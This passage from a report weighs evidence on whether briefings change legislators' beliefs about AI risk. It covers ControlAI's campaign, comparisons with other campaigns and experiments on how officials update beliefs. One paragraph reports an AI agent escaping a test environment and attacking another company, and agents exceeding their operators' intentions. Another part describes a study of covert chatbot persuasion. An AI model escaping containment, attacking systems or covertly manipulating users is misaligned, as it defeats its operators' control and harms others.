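ControlAI's conversion rate has risen too, from about one in three in May 2025 to about 48.5 per cent a year later. The later figure counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, so it leaves out those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. If that rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings that lgonza and the co-author count, about 78 people signed after a meeting and about 47 of the 125 supporters signed some other way. The signatures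 of those 47, more than a third of the supporters, would not be evidence that a briefing worked.

If a third of the first 70 people briefed had signed, and 78 of all 160 eventually did, then about 55 signatures came later, equal to about 61 per cent of the other 90 people. Either later briefings worked almost twice as well as early ones, or some people briefed early signed months afterwards, which would mean that the effect of a briefing sometimes grows. Readers could check which happened if ControlAI published the dates of each lawmaker's briefing and signature.

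Even exact dates wouldn't show that lawmakers changed their beliefs, because ControlAI's figures include no survey of those beliefs before the briefings, no control group and no follow-up survey. Kestin and Soares at least asked their Harvard audience the same question twice.

### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author judge ControlAI's results by comparing them with eight other UK campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI recruits parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group. The conflict of interest that lgonza disclosed applies to both of them. Some ControlAI staff founded their group, Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Their data on ControlAI came from its website, its impact report and its staff.

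Dividing each campaign's total by its duration gives a rough recruitment rate for the six of the eight that sought support from national politicians. The other two were Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote, which collected pledges from voters, and a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge for local councillors.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs who signed a motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
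| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (opposing net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

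ControlAI ranks near the top only because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. It gained 5.8 Westminster supporters a month, of whom about three were MPs. That MP rate is less than half that of the People's Pledge, which had a similar number of staff working on Parliament. ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date, since García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza and the co-author start counting.

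The raw rates don't reflect that ControlAI had a harder task than the People's Pledge. ControlAI recruited dozens of MPs to an unfamiliar cause without contacts, whereas the People's Pledge asked for a referendum that 61 per cent of the public already wanted, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

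The comparison can't show that briefings change beliefs, because none of the nine campaigns measured beliefs. When an issue is prominent and people already have views on it, signatures can come very quickly and be little evidence of persuasion. The councillors' pledge, for example, gathered 1,152 signatures in two months during the war in Gaza, through an online form that most signatories presumably filled in without a briefing.

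### Other reasons lawmakers might sign

Self-selection is one rival explanation, since García Martínez's 140 briefings included only about 59 MPs, or 9 per cent of the House of Commons. Some of ControlAI's supporters had long been interested in AI. Viscount Camrose, who is listed on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK, is a former minister for AI. In the Lords debate of 8 January, transcribed on Parallel Parliament, a peer asked the government to prevent superintelligence from being built in the UK and recalled that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties. Cold outreach reaches people with no record of interest in AI, which reduces self-selection but doesn't eliminate it.

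Constituents have also written to lawmakers using ControlAI's online tools, and people in the UK and the US had sent more than 160,000 messages this way by early 2026. UK subscribers had sent just over 10,000 by May, so most went to American politicians. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to these emails alone. That may understate their effect, because an MP who has had several emails about superintelligence is more likely to accept a briefing on it, and a signature that follows is then attributed to the briefing. García Martínez agrees that the emails made the problem more salient.

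Colleagues have probably mattered more. Once several dozen parliamentarians had signed, supporters started introducing ControlAI to others, and some lawmakers got involved without any contact from the campaign. One successful meeting can therefore produce several signatures, which helps the campaign but makes the effect of a single briefing harder to measure.

AI itself was also in the news. García Martínez attributes her campaign's progress partly to visible harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, and to the speed of AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign's supporters, told Ahmed that dangers like this should be at the centre of public debate. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister, Narayan (2026),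 told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to support the bill. Some would have signed without the incidents, and a few might have signed even if they had never met ControlAI.

The prime minister's views are even harder to trace to briefings. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026, but Ahmed was still calling Burnham the new prime minister at the end of July, so the briefing probably took place under his predecessor. The Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. By then he had been in office through a summer of incidents, with officials and an AI minister to advise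 him. ControlAI may have influenced him indirectly, but his speech can be explained without that influence.

### Lobbying on the other side

Lawmakers and ministers also hear from the AI industry, which has far more staff to send. lgonza and a co-author count 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology between late 2024 and late 2025, about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 of them, more than the 28 held by everyone outside the industry combined. ControlAI had none at that department and about one elsewhere in government. Twelve AI companies and other AI organisations had also hired outside lobbying firms.

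In the United States, Amazon employed 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, a total of 299, according to a count quoted by García Martínez. ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefing Congress. Many of the companies' lobbyists presumably work on tax, competition and other matters rather than AI. Ahead of the November 2026 midterms, Silicon Valley companies and investors were also raising up to $200 million for two super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns, to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development.

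In the UK, companies concentrate on ministers and senior officials, who make policy, while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers, who have little power over it. This is consistent with events in September, when many backbenchers supported a ban and the government rejected it, although the government may have had good reasons of its own. The official figures also leave out a lot of lobbying, because MPs don't have to disclose their meetings and companies' in-house teams don't appear in the register of lobbyists. Several MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

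### Do signatories keep their position?

Since ControlAI hasn't surveyed its supporters over time, their later actions are the best evidence of whether their views last. Several have acted again. Sobel signed the statement, then proposed the amendment in March and the bill in September. In a PoliticsHome article, he called superintelligence a national security threat that the UK should raise during its G20 presidency next year. John McDonnell, a Labour MP, signed the statement, the amendment and the September letter. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, signed the statement and the amendment.

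Some supporters have also moved to a stronger position than the one they first signed, which would be unlikely if they had signed only to be polite. The UK statement calls for binding regulation. By December 2025 a Labour supporter was arguing for a law against pursuing superintelligence, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The September letter also went further than the statement, and its signatories included 15 former ministers.

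These are the most active supporters, however, and a campaign probably knows most about people who stay in touch with it. The September letter gives a rough check on the others. If all of its 70 or so signatories were among the 93 Westminster supporters counted in May, about three quarters of the 93 acted again within months. The share is lower if any signatories were new. Even on the most generous count, at least a dozen of the 93 didn't sign. Some may have believed in the risk but disagreed with a ban, and others may have been away or unwilling to oppose the government. Comparing the names on the two lists would give an actual retention rate, at least for public positions.

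Withdrawals are harder to see, because a supporter who loses interest can just stay silent and ControlAI has no reason to announce it. The effect of a single briefing may also have little to sustain it. García Martínez held just over 150 meetings, of which 140 were introductory, so only around a dozen were follow-ups, though her supporters still hear from the campaign in other ways.

Elections can also end a commitment by removing lawmakers from office, though their beliefs may well last. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count of ControlAI's supporters, so some of the 32 supporters in devolved legislatures may already have left office.

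### Views that change without a briefing

Officials' opinions on AI can change a lot without any campaign. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently in both years, while Republicans shifted towards majority support between the two surveys. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

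The survey covered AI policy in general, so it can't show how many of these officials came to fear extinction. It does show why a control group is needed, because a campaign that had briefed Republican officials between the two surveys would have found a rise in support for regulation and probably taken credit for it. ControlAI's campaign ran during even faster AI progress, so its rising conversion rate could reflect better briefings, lawmakers who were already worried before the meeting, or both.

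News can also make people believe in a risk without making it a priority. In a mid-2026 poll of US voters, 27 per cent thought that human extinction by AI was likely, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. Even if everyone in the 6 per cent was also in the 27 per cent, more than three quarters of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Some may have answered a strange question casually. Others may think that voting can't affect AI, or may care more about this year's housing costs than about a catastrophe at some unknown date.

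*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by an advocate who declares a personal stake in the work, argues that the release of the model Fable 5 briefly drew policymakers' attention but that they were still worried about the wrong risks. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what to do about the problem, because "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since mentioned practical next steps earlier in her meetings. That might make a briefing more likely to lead to action, even if it doesn't further change what the lawmaker believes.

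## Survey experiments that showed officials new evidence

Researchers who study how officials use evidence take a programme whose effect has already been measured, such as a savings incentive, and ask each official to guess how well it worked. They then show the real result to some of the officials, chosen at random, and question everyone again. Campaign records show what lawmakers did after a meeting about AI, but nobody asked those lawmakers beforehand what they believed.

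Because the guess and the result are both numbers, researchers can also estimate how much weight an official gave the new evidence:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{second answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{result} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose an official guesses that a nursery programme would raise test scores in her town by 20 points, learns that a trial abroad found 10, and revises her guess to 14. She has moved 6 of the 10 points between her guess and the trial's result, so she gave the trial a weight of 0.6. If she had ignored the trial, the weight would be 0. A weight below 1 doesn't necessarily mean she is stubborn, since her town may differ from the place where the trial happened.

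### Officials who learned a trial result

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that municipal officials in Brazil were willing to pay for research evidence. The 764 officials, most of them mayors, came from 579 municipalities. Each official, working alone on a tablet, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered the result of one trial, picked at random from four in Jamaica, Colombia and the United States, and described only its location and sample size. Officials could bid for the result with tickets for a lottery for a trip to the United States, and the average bid was worth roughly $36. The researchers then used a random draw to determine which bidders saw the result, and some officials got it free.

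On average, officials who saw the result moved partway from their first guess toward the trial's finding. They gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, though less than statistical theory recommends, and they treated trials from rich and poorer countries alike. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials accepted good news more readily than bad, or interpreted results to fit their existing beliefs, but note that their estimates were imprecise.

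A private screen and a real price both reduce the pressure to be polite, so this is fairly good evidence that elected leaders revise their beliefs. The researchers measured the change within minutes, however. (They also ran a separate experiment on whether mayors adopt a policy after hearing evidence for it, and there the effect on beliefs about the policy was still present 15 to 24 months later.)

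Another group of officials did seem to prefer good news. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) describes a study in which the economists Vivalt and Coville questioned 378 policymakers recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The policymakers were optimistic about development programmes. They revised their views when they saw robust evidence, and revised them more when a programme had worked better than they expected.

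Briscese and List studied how officials respond to disappointing evidence. Several US states give families a small deposit for opening a college savings account, but nobody had tested whether this works. With the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, they emailed 7,500 residents in four equal groups, offering nothing, $10, $50 or $100. Four people opened an account, including one who had been offered nothing. When the researchers repeated the trial with 150,000 residents, 21 people opened an account.

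Before a national conference in May 2024, the researchers invited about 1,200 registrants, mostly staff of state treasurers' offices, to guess the results of the first trial. The 143 who took part expected 5 per cent of the residents who had been offered nothing to open an account, or about 94 people, but only one did. The researchers showed the results to about half of these officials, who then sharply lowered their forecasts for the larger trial and moved a hypothetical $100,000 away from expanding the incentive and towards trials of other ideas. Officials who had seen the results were also more doubtful when asked later in the survey, among questions about their jobs, how well such incentives work.

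The bad news may also have made officials less interested in experiments in general. Those who had seen the results rated their interest in a meeting about a research partnership at 60 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for the others. Four per cent of them clicked on a link to learn more about trials, against 11 per cent of the others. Briscese and List conclude that officials generalised too far from one disappointing result. That is possible, but 11 per cent of half the sample is about eight people, and both differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers put similar questions to 1,200 members of the public, the same news did not change support for experiments, but it reduced trust in the agency that had run the trial.

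The officials might instead have decided that this particular study was poor. To separate the two explanations, Briscese and List (2026) registered a plan for a second survey, *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, which has the same title as their earlier paper. It would survey 100 to 300 savings officials around the time of a conference in June 2026. The officials would forecast the result of a published trial in which employers' letters about how much colleagues saved failed to raise saving. One group would then see nothing more, another would see the result, and a third would see the result with an explanation of why the study was reliable. If officials lose interest because they distrust the study, the explanation should restore their interest.

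The plan also includes a choice with something at stake, in which each official divides 100 lottery tickets between a free evaluation of a programme by University of Chicago researchers and a $1,000 donation to charity. Other questions cover how much officials fear press criticism or budget cuts if one of their programmes turned out not to work. Like the first survey, this one takes place in a single sitting.

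Following officials over time is harder in surveys like this one because so few take part. Briscese and List cite several comparable surveys. One recruited 191 US federal employees in six months, another got 126 complete responses from 725 Dutch parliamentarians, and a third got 88 from 815 German local leaders. If half of such a sample dropped out, researchers could detect only very large effects.

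### A policy brief and three months of surveys

Researchers in another experiment did go back to their participants and had the same problem. In 2011 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation tested whether policy briefs have any effect. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) reports that of the more than 75,000 people emailed through development mailing lists, 807 completed a first survey.

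The brief covered farming programmes meant to improve children's nutrition in poor countries. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found that these programmes got families to grow and eat more of the targeted foods, but found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, possibly because the studies were too small to detect one. This cautious message conflicted with what many participants believed.

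Beynon and colleagues randomly divided the 807 participants into four groups. One read the basic three-page brief. Another read the brief with an added opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, the institute's director. A third read the same material, but with the opinion piece attributed to an unspecified research fellow. The placebo group read a similar-looking brief on international development goals, with nothing specific about the farming programmes. Participants answered questions roughly a week before they received the brief, soon after, one week later and three months later. Each time, they said whether they thought each programme worked and how strong the evidence was, and they could answer "don't know".

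The brief mainly affected people who had started with no opinion. Compared with the placebo group, the share who gave an opinion on the strength of the evidence rose by 27 percentage points for bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients), 20 for small fisheries and 17 for home gardens. It rose by 11 points for dairy farming, which was not clearly different from zero. The share who gave an opinion on whether the programmes worked rose only for bio-fortification, by 22 points. The brief had no effect on opinions about subjects it didn't cover, such as deworming, so the increases probably didn't just reflect a general willingness to answer.

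People who already had a view mostly kept it. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), those who formed their first opinion of the evidence on bio-fortification rated it 1.9 on average, while the average among those who already had an opinion fell only from 2.7 to 2.4. Beynon and colleagues would have rated it 1. These are raw averages, and when the researchers compared all the brief's readers with the placebo group, they found no significant change in ratings. In the journal version, *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) conclude that the brief helped some readers form an opinion, but they found no evidence that it changed prior beliefs.

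The people who kept their views didn't dislike the brief. Those who had been most confident in home gardens or bio-fortification rated it as more convincing than others did, although it contradicted them. Beynon and colleagues had expected the reverse. These readers would have given a briefer good feedback without having changed their minds.

Some readers misunderstood the brief and said that bio-fortification was a proven solution. Others correctly said that it was promising but unproven, and others copied out the first line. In later interviews, two people who still overestimated the evidence could remember little of the brief.

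The placebo group changed too. After one round of questions, the share with an opinion on whether home gardens worked had risen by 10 percentage points, and the share with an opinion on dairy farming by 12, although the researchers had given them nothing to read about either. Beynon and colleagues suggest that the questions may have prompted people to think about the topics or look them up. Surveying legislators before a briefing may have the same effect.

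Participants dropped out quickly, as the number who answered each survey shows.

| Survey | Placebo brief | Basic brief | Haddad's opinion added | Unnamed fellow's opinion added | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the brief | 202 | 203 | 201 | 201 | 807 |
| Soon after | 104 | 106 | 99 | 103 | 412 |
| One week later | 61 | 67 | 63 | 71 | 262 |
| Three months later | 59 | 55 | 55 | 64 | 233 |

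Summer holidays, spam filters and confusion over which survey was which seem to have contributed to the dropout. The four groups at least shrank at similar rates, though people who worked on farming or nutrition were more likely to stay. Evans, then a World Bank economist, wrote in *Do policy briefs change beliefs?* that dropout on this scale moves the results "from the convincing category to the interesting category".

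The remaining groups were also too small to show whether the new opinions lasted. With 59 people left in the placebo group and 174 in the others, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of about 21 points or more in the share with an opinion. The 27-point effect on bio-fortification would just have shown up if it had lasted in full, but would probably have gone unnoticed if it had halved. The appendix on persistence tracks the ratings, which hadn't clearly moved in the first place, rather than the share with an opinion, and Beynon and colleagues say that the groups are too small to support conclusions.

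The effect on how convincing people found the brief grew over time. Soon after reading, people found the two versions with an opinion piece no more convincing than the placebo brief. Three months later, both versions scored about 0.3 points higher than the placebo on a five-point scale. Beynon and colleagues think the effect of an opinion may build slowly. But the few people still in the study by then may equally have been those who had liked the opinion piece, and one of the two differences was only borderline significant.

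The researchers also asked people after three months whether they had done what they planned. Of those who had planned to tell someone the brief's message, 61 per cent said they had done so, and 56 per cent of those who had planned to forward it said they had. A smaller share reported following through on harder actions. Seven of the 18 who had planned to change a policy or practice said they had done so, as did three of the 19 who had planned to commission research. These figures are self-reported and include the placebo group.

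A week later, people who had read the brief reported hardly more action than the placebo group, and the clearest difference was that the placebo group had looked up more research. People who read policy briefs probably forward and discuss them whatever the subject. Including Haddad's opinion piece did seem to make readers more likely to pass the brief on or talk about it, which Beynon and colleagues attribute to readers finding that version more convincing.

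Few of the participants were policymakers like the legislators who attend AI briefings. About 60 per cent worked for international aid organisations or charities, 80 per cent had at least a master's degree, and half rated their own influence on government decisions about farming and nutrition at 2 or less out of 10. Evans notes that only about 1 per cent of those invited took part, so they were probably unusually interested or had time to spare. He also cites a survey of about 500 people involved in policy in Latin America and South Asia, who ranked briefs near the bottom of a list of useful sources. According to Beynon and colleagues, people in a similar survey preferred events and advice from individual experts. That gives some reason to expect more from a meeting than from an email, though people can find a source useful without changing their minds because of it.

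### How fast persuasion fades in the public

The second Brazilian experiment found a lasting effect on beliefs, but the other studies of officials give no usable estimate of how quickly a change fades. Research on ordinary people has measured fading more often, and a recent experiment shows why researchers need to measure more than once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. The covert arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point, which was not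 clearly different from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The two figures measure different things. The researchers measured the 21 points straight after the conversation, before any effect could fade, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Four in ten people in the covert group never received one. Even so, people whose ordinary chats gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, though they had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges. These results give little reason to hope that legislators will absorb concern about AI from passing references. A direct conversation looks much more effective, at least on the same day.

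The effect seems to have faded within the covert group. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, 0.06 among those with an opening in the final week, and 0.03 overall. Velez and colleagues warn that these groups weren't randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if a brief mention wears off within days. Earlier in the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later, so 60 per cent of the effect remained.

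Here is that result beside the longer follow-ups from earlier in the report.

| Time since the conversation | Who did the persuading | Subject | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Chatbot | Social media | 60% |
| 1 month | Chatbot | Political issues | 36–42% |
| 5–10 months | Chatbot | UK policy | 14% |
| 5–10 months | Humans, including debaters and canvassers | UK policy | 5% |

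The studies differ too much to give an exact rate of decay, but they all suggest that much of the effect is lost within months. If the figure for human persuaders applied to the hypothetical briefing that raised support by 16 points, less than one point would remain by the time a bill came up.

Effects on behaviour can also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues also had professional canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which raised the average gift by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave these people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference. Effects on feelings can fade even faster. The Democrats in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* had gained about 10 points of warmth towards Republicans and lost most of it within a week. Earlier work cited in that paper found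 that the effects of single conversations between real people on opposite sides had also faded by a three-month follow-up.

The evidence is mixed on García Martínez's warning that dense technical pitches persuade only briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it persuaded people that day. The AI systems made far more claims than the humans did, yet at least as large a share of their effect lasted, so density may not be what makes an argument forgettable. But participants could reread the text, which a legislator listening to a visitor can't do.

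### Which results carry over to AI risk

The experiments with officials worked because they could draw on the results of completed trials. No trial can measure the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and informed people's forecasts of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A change in an official's belief about this risk is therefore harder to interpret than a change prompted by trial results.

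Briscese and List calculate how far a result ought to move someone's beliefs. For example, an official might be 90 per cent sure that savings incentives work, then see a trial that finds no effect. If the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one, it would find nothing 20 per cent of the time if the incentives work and 95 per cent of the time if they don't. The result is therefore 4.75 times as likely if the incentives don't work, so the official's odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:4.75, which leaves her 65 per cent sure.

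A legislator's response to the 2023 statement on extinction risk should depend on how much more likely the heads of AI companies would be to sign it if the risk were real than if it weren't. A legislator who thinks they would be twice as likely should raise their estimate of the risk from, say, 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. One who believes that executives would sign either way, to make their products sound powerful, should stay at 5 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and no trial has measured which legislator's assumption is right. The finding that most Brazilian officials gave weight to a trial therefore gives only limited guidance on how many legislators will give weight to a warning, and nobody can calculate how much weight they ought to give it.

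Researchers could not reward legislators for being right about human extinction, so they would also lose their best protection against polite answers. Hjort and colleagues rewarded officials for accurate estimates of what the trials had found, and Briscese and List entered accurate forecasters into a draw for gift cards.

Some relevant facts are measurable, though. Researchers could ask legislators to guess what AI researchers think the chance of extinction is, tell half of them that the median answer in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent, and then ask everyone for their estimate again. They could do the same with safety test results or the number of serious incidents. This would show whether legislators take in facts about AI, which seems likely given the results above. It wouldn't show whether those facts persuade them that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The sceptics in the adversarial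 collaboration on AI risk knew the facts and were not persuaded.

Officials' preference for good news may extend to AI risk, but it is a weak basis for predictions. Warnings about AI are bad news, so officials with this preference would accept a company's reassurance more easily than a campaigner's warning. However, good news in Vivalt and Coville's study meant that an aid programme had worked better than expected, and the Brazilian officials showed little sign of the same preference.

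The savings officials' response to the disappointing trial depended most on whether their own organisation often used such incentives. Officials whose organisations did may have had good evidence of their own, or they may have been reluctant to doubt their own programmes. A minister who has promised growth through AI could be in the same position. Briscese and List also cite a study in which politicians were more willing to adopt a proven policy when the research came from a source on their own side. If the source matters when there is a trial result to look at, it probably matters even more when there isn't one. Some supporters of ControlAI's campaign signed after trusted colleagues had done so, which fits this pattern.

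The policy brief is the closest parallel, because its message was also uncertain. The message was that a popular idea was unproven, but several readers came away thinking it was proven. A legislator who hears that AI has perhaps a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe could just as easily remember that experts predict disaster, or that they don't really know. The main finding was that the brief gave opinions to people who had none and didn't change the opinions of others. That finding didn't depend on there being a trial, and it fits the Harvard audience, where newcomers' views changed most. A briefing may well give a parliamentarian who is new to the subject a first opinion, but that opinion will be harder to keep than it was to form if the next visitor is the first person to argue the other side.

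## Field experiments that briefed or wrote to legislators

In these field experiments, researchers randomly choose which legislators hear about a bill or receive an email, then look up what all the legislators did. A common measure is cosponsorship, in which a legislator adds her name to a colleague's bill to show support. Public records cover every legislator, so attrition is rarely a problem, and a legislator who only wants to please a visitor has to do so publicly. But as with ControlAI's list of signatures, the records don't show what legislators believe, since a legislator can form an opinion without acting on it.

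### Briefings from inside the legislature

The best evidence on face-to-face briefings comes from *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018). Zelizer, a political scientist, spent two years in an American state legislature, where he worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of members that dealt with veterans' issues. He doesn't name the state but describes the legislature's short sessions, modest salaries and small staff.

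Zelizer took 16 bills, nearly all of that session's proposals on veterans, and randomly assigned four to each of 76 legislators. He met the legislators individually to explain their four bills and gave them a one-page report on each, covering current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have helped students training as military officers keep a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he left out what interest groups and other politicians wanted. He didn't tell them he would later check which bills they had signed. All 76 agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 in person.

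Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills that Zelizer was assigned to explain to them and 8.1 per cent of the bills he wasn't. After he adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The briefings covered 304 combinations of a legislator and a bill, and 41 of these ended in a cosponsorship. At the control group's rate, about 25 would have happened anyway, so the briefings had a modest effect, adding roughly 16 signatures, or one for every five legislators he met. Without a control group, all 41 would have been credited to the briefings. ControlAI's conversion rate has this weakness, since it doesn't separate out the support that would have come anyway.

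Zelizer considered whether the briefings worked only by making legislators aware that the bills existed. If so, they should have mattered less for bills that reached a floor vote, because members hear about those bills anyway. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2).

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and he criticized the bill in his briefings. Among legislators who hadn't heard about the error from him, 78 per cent cosponsored the bill and 93 per cent voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those who had. So legislators weren't just thanking him by cosponsoring whatever bill he briefed them on, although they might have been following the tone of his briefing. This evidence comes from one of the 16 bills, and he singled it out afterwards.

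The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor, which Zelizer measured by how often they signed the sponsor's other bills. Briefings roughly doubled cosponsorship among legislators with an average record of agreement, from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent, but made little difference among those who rarely signed the sponsor's bills. If briefings on AI risk work the same way, they will win over lawmakers who already distrust technology companies or like regulation, and have little effect on the others.

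Conditions were also unusually favourable. Veterans are popular with both parties, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented them, so little else competed with the briefing. On AI risk, legislators also hear from a large industry. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as health insurance.

### How support spreads between colleagues

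Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year and used data from both years to test whether briefing one legislator affected her officemates. Legislators cosponsored 10.4 per cent of bills when neither they nor an officemate had been assigned a briefing. That rate rose by 4.5 percentage points when only the legislator was briefed and by 3.5 points when only an officemate was. When both were briefed, it rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two separate effects.

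For every ten signatures that the briefings produced directly, nearly eight more came from officemates of the briefed legislators. Zelizer can't tell whether officemates discussed the bills or just copied each other. The effect was almost entirely on bills that reached the floor, where an officemate's briefing added 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to consult their officemates once they have to vote, so a legislator who hears about AI catastrophe when no bill is pending may never have that conversation.

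Briefings are also harder to evaluate when legislators pass on what they hear. If researchers ran an experiment that briefed half the members of a parliament on AI risk, some of the other half would hear the argument from colleagues. The control group's beliefs would then change too, and the briefings would look less effective than they were.

In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer reports that legislators received the information between weeks five and eight of a session of about fourteen weeks. Their cosponsorship began to rise around weeks eight and nine and kept rising until week thirteen. Their officemates' cosponsorship rose from about week ten or twelve. The delay is some evidence that legislators did not cosponsor out of courtesy, because a legislator who signs to be polite has no reason to wait a month.

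A growing total of signatures on a bill isn't evidence that legislators' beliefs lasted, because early signatories may have lost interest without withdrawing their names. The measurements also end with the session, at most about nine weeks after a briefing.

The evidence for a longer period is only indirect. Some years before the experiment, the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans. The median member of the lower house cosponsored 12.5 per cent of veterans' bills in the committee's last two-year term and 4.7 per cent in the next. Support for other kinds of bills didn't fall in the same way. Zelizer suggests that members had depended on the committee for information and were less willing to take a position without it. Other things may have changed between the two terms, but the drop suggests that support for a cause may depend on a steady supply of information rather than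 on what legislators remember from earlier years.

### Discussion across party lines

Zelizer also tested group discussion, in a caucus of 16 first-term members from both parties. They proposed 45 bills, and for each member he picked one at random to present at a caucus meeting. He told them which bill only once the meeting had started, so the choice couldn't influence who came. Nine members attended, which left 25 bills, nine of them picked for discussion.

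Members of the sponsor's own party were no more likely to sign the bills drawn for discussion than the other bills. Members of the other party signed 3.9 per cent of the bills not drawn and about 4.4 points more of those that were, which brought them close to the sponsor's own party. Zelizer's explanation is that politicians hear less about the other side's proposals and so have more to learn from a conversation. He also estimates that discussion raised the other party's votes by 35 points, but only eight bills came to a vote, and the simple difference between the two groups was 10 points. There is no sign that discussion helped bills pass. Zelizer's later study of two such experiments reports that discussion raised cosponsorship, according to *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs 2023), a paper for the Institute for Replication.

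Such support can disappear quickly, as it did for one bill outside the experiment. A Democrat told the caucus about his plan to require booster seats in cars for children up to age twelve, and a Republican at the meeting cosponsored it. The bill passed both houses, with two thirds of the lower house in favour. Conservative activists then attacked it on radio and social media as government interference in parenting. The legislature recalled the bill from the governor and killed it, with about two thirds of the lower house now against. The Republican cosponsor withdrew his name, and Republicans then obstructed the sponsor's other bills.

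Nobody at the caucus meeting had warned that activists might object. A briefing on AI risk that omits the opposing arguments could leave a legislator just as unprepared for objections. Other legislators also learn from her experience, and next time they may have less trust in the person who persuaded her.

### When the messenger is a lobbyist

Most people who brief legislators about AI risk don't work for the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) covers the second year of the veterans experiment, in which an outsider and a staffer from the Veterans Caucus both briefed legislators. They gave the same information about the same bills, and the researchers randomly chose which legislators each would see. The outsider was a disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own local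 television show. He met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators, and the staffer met 25 of 29.

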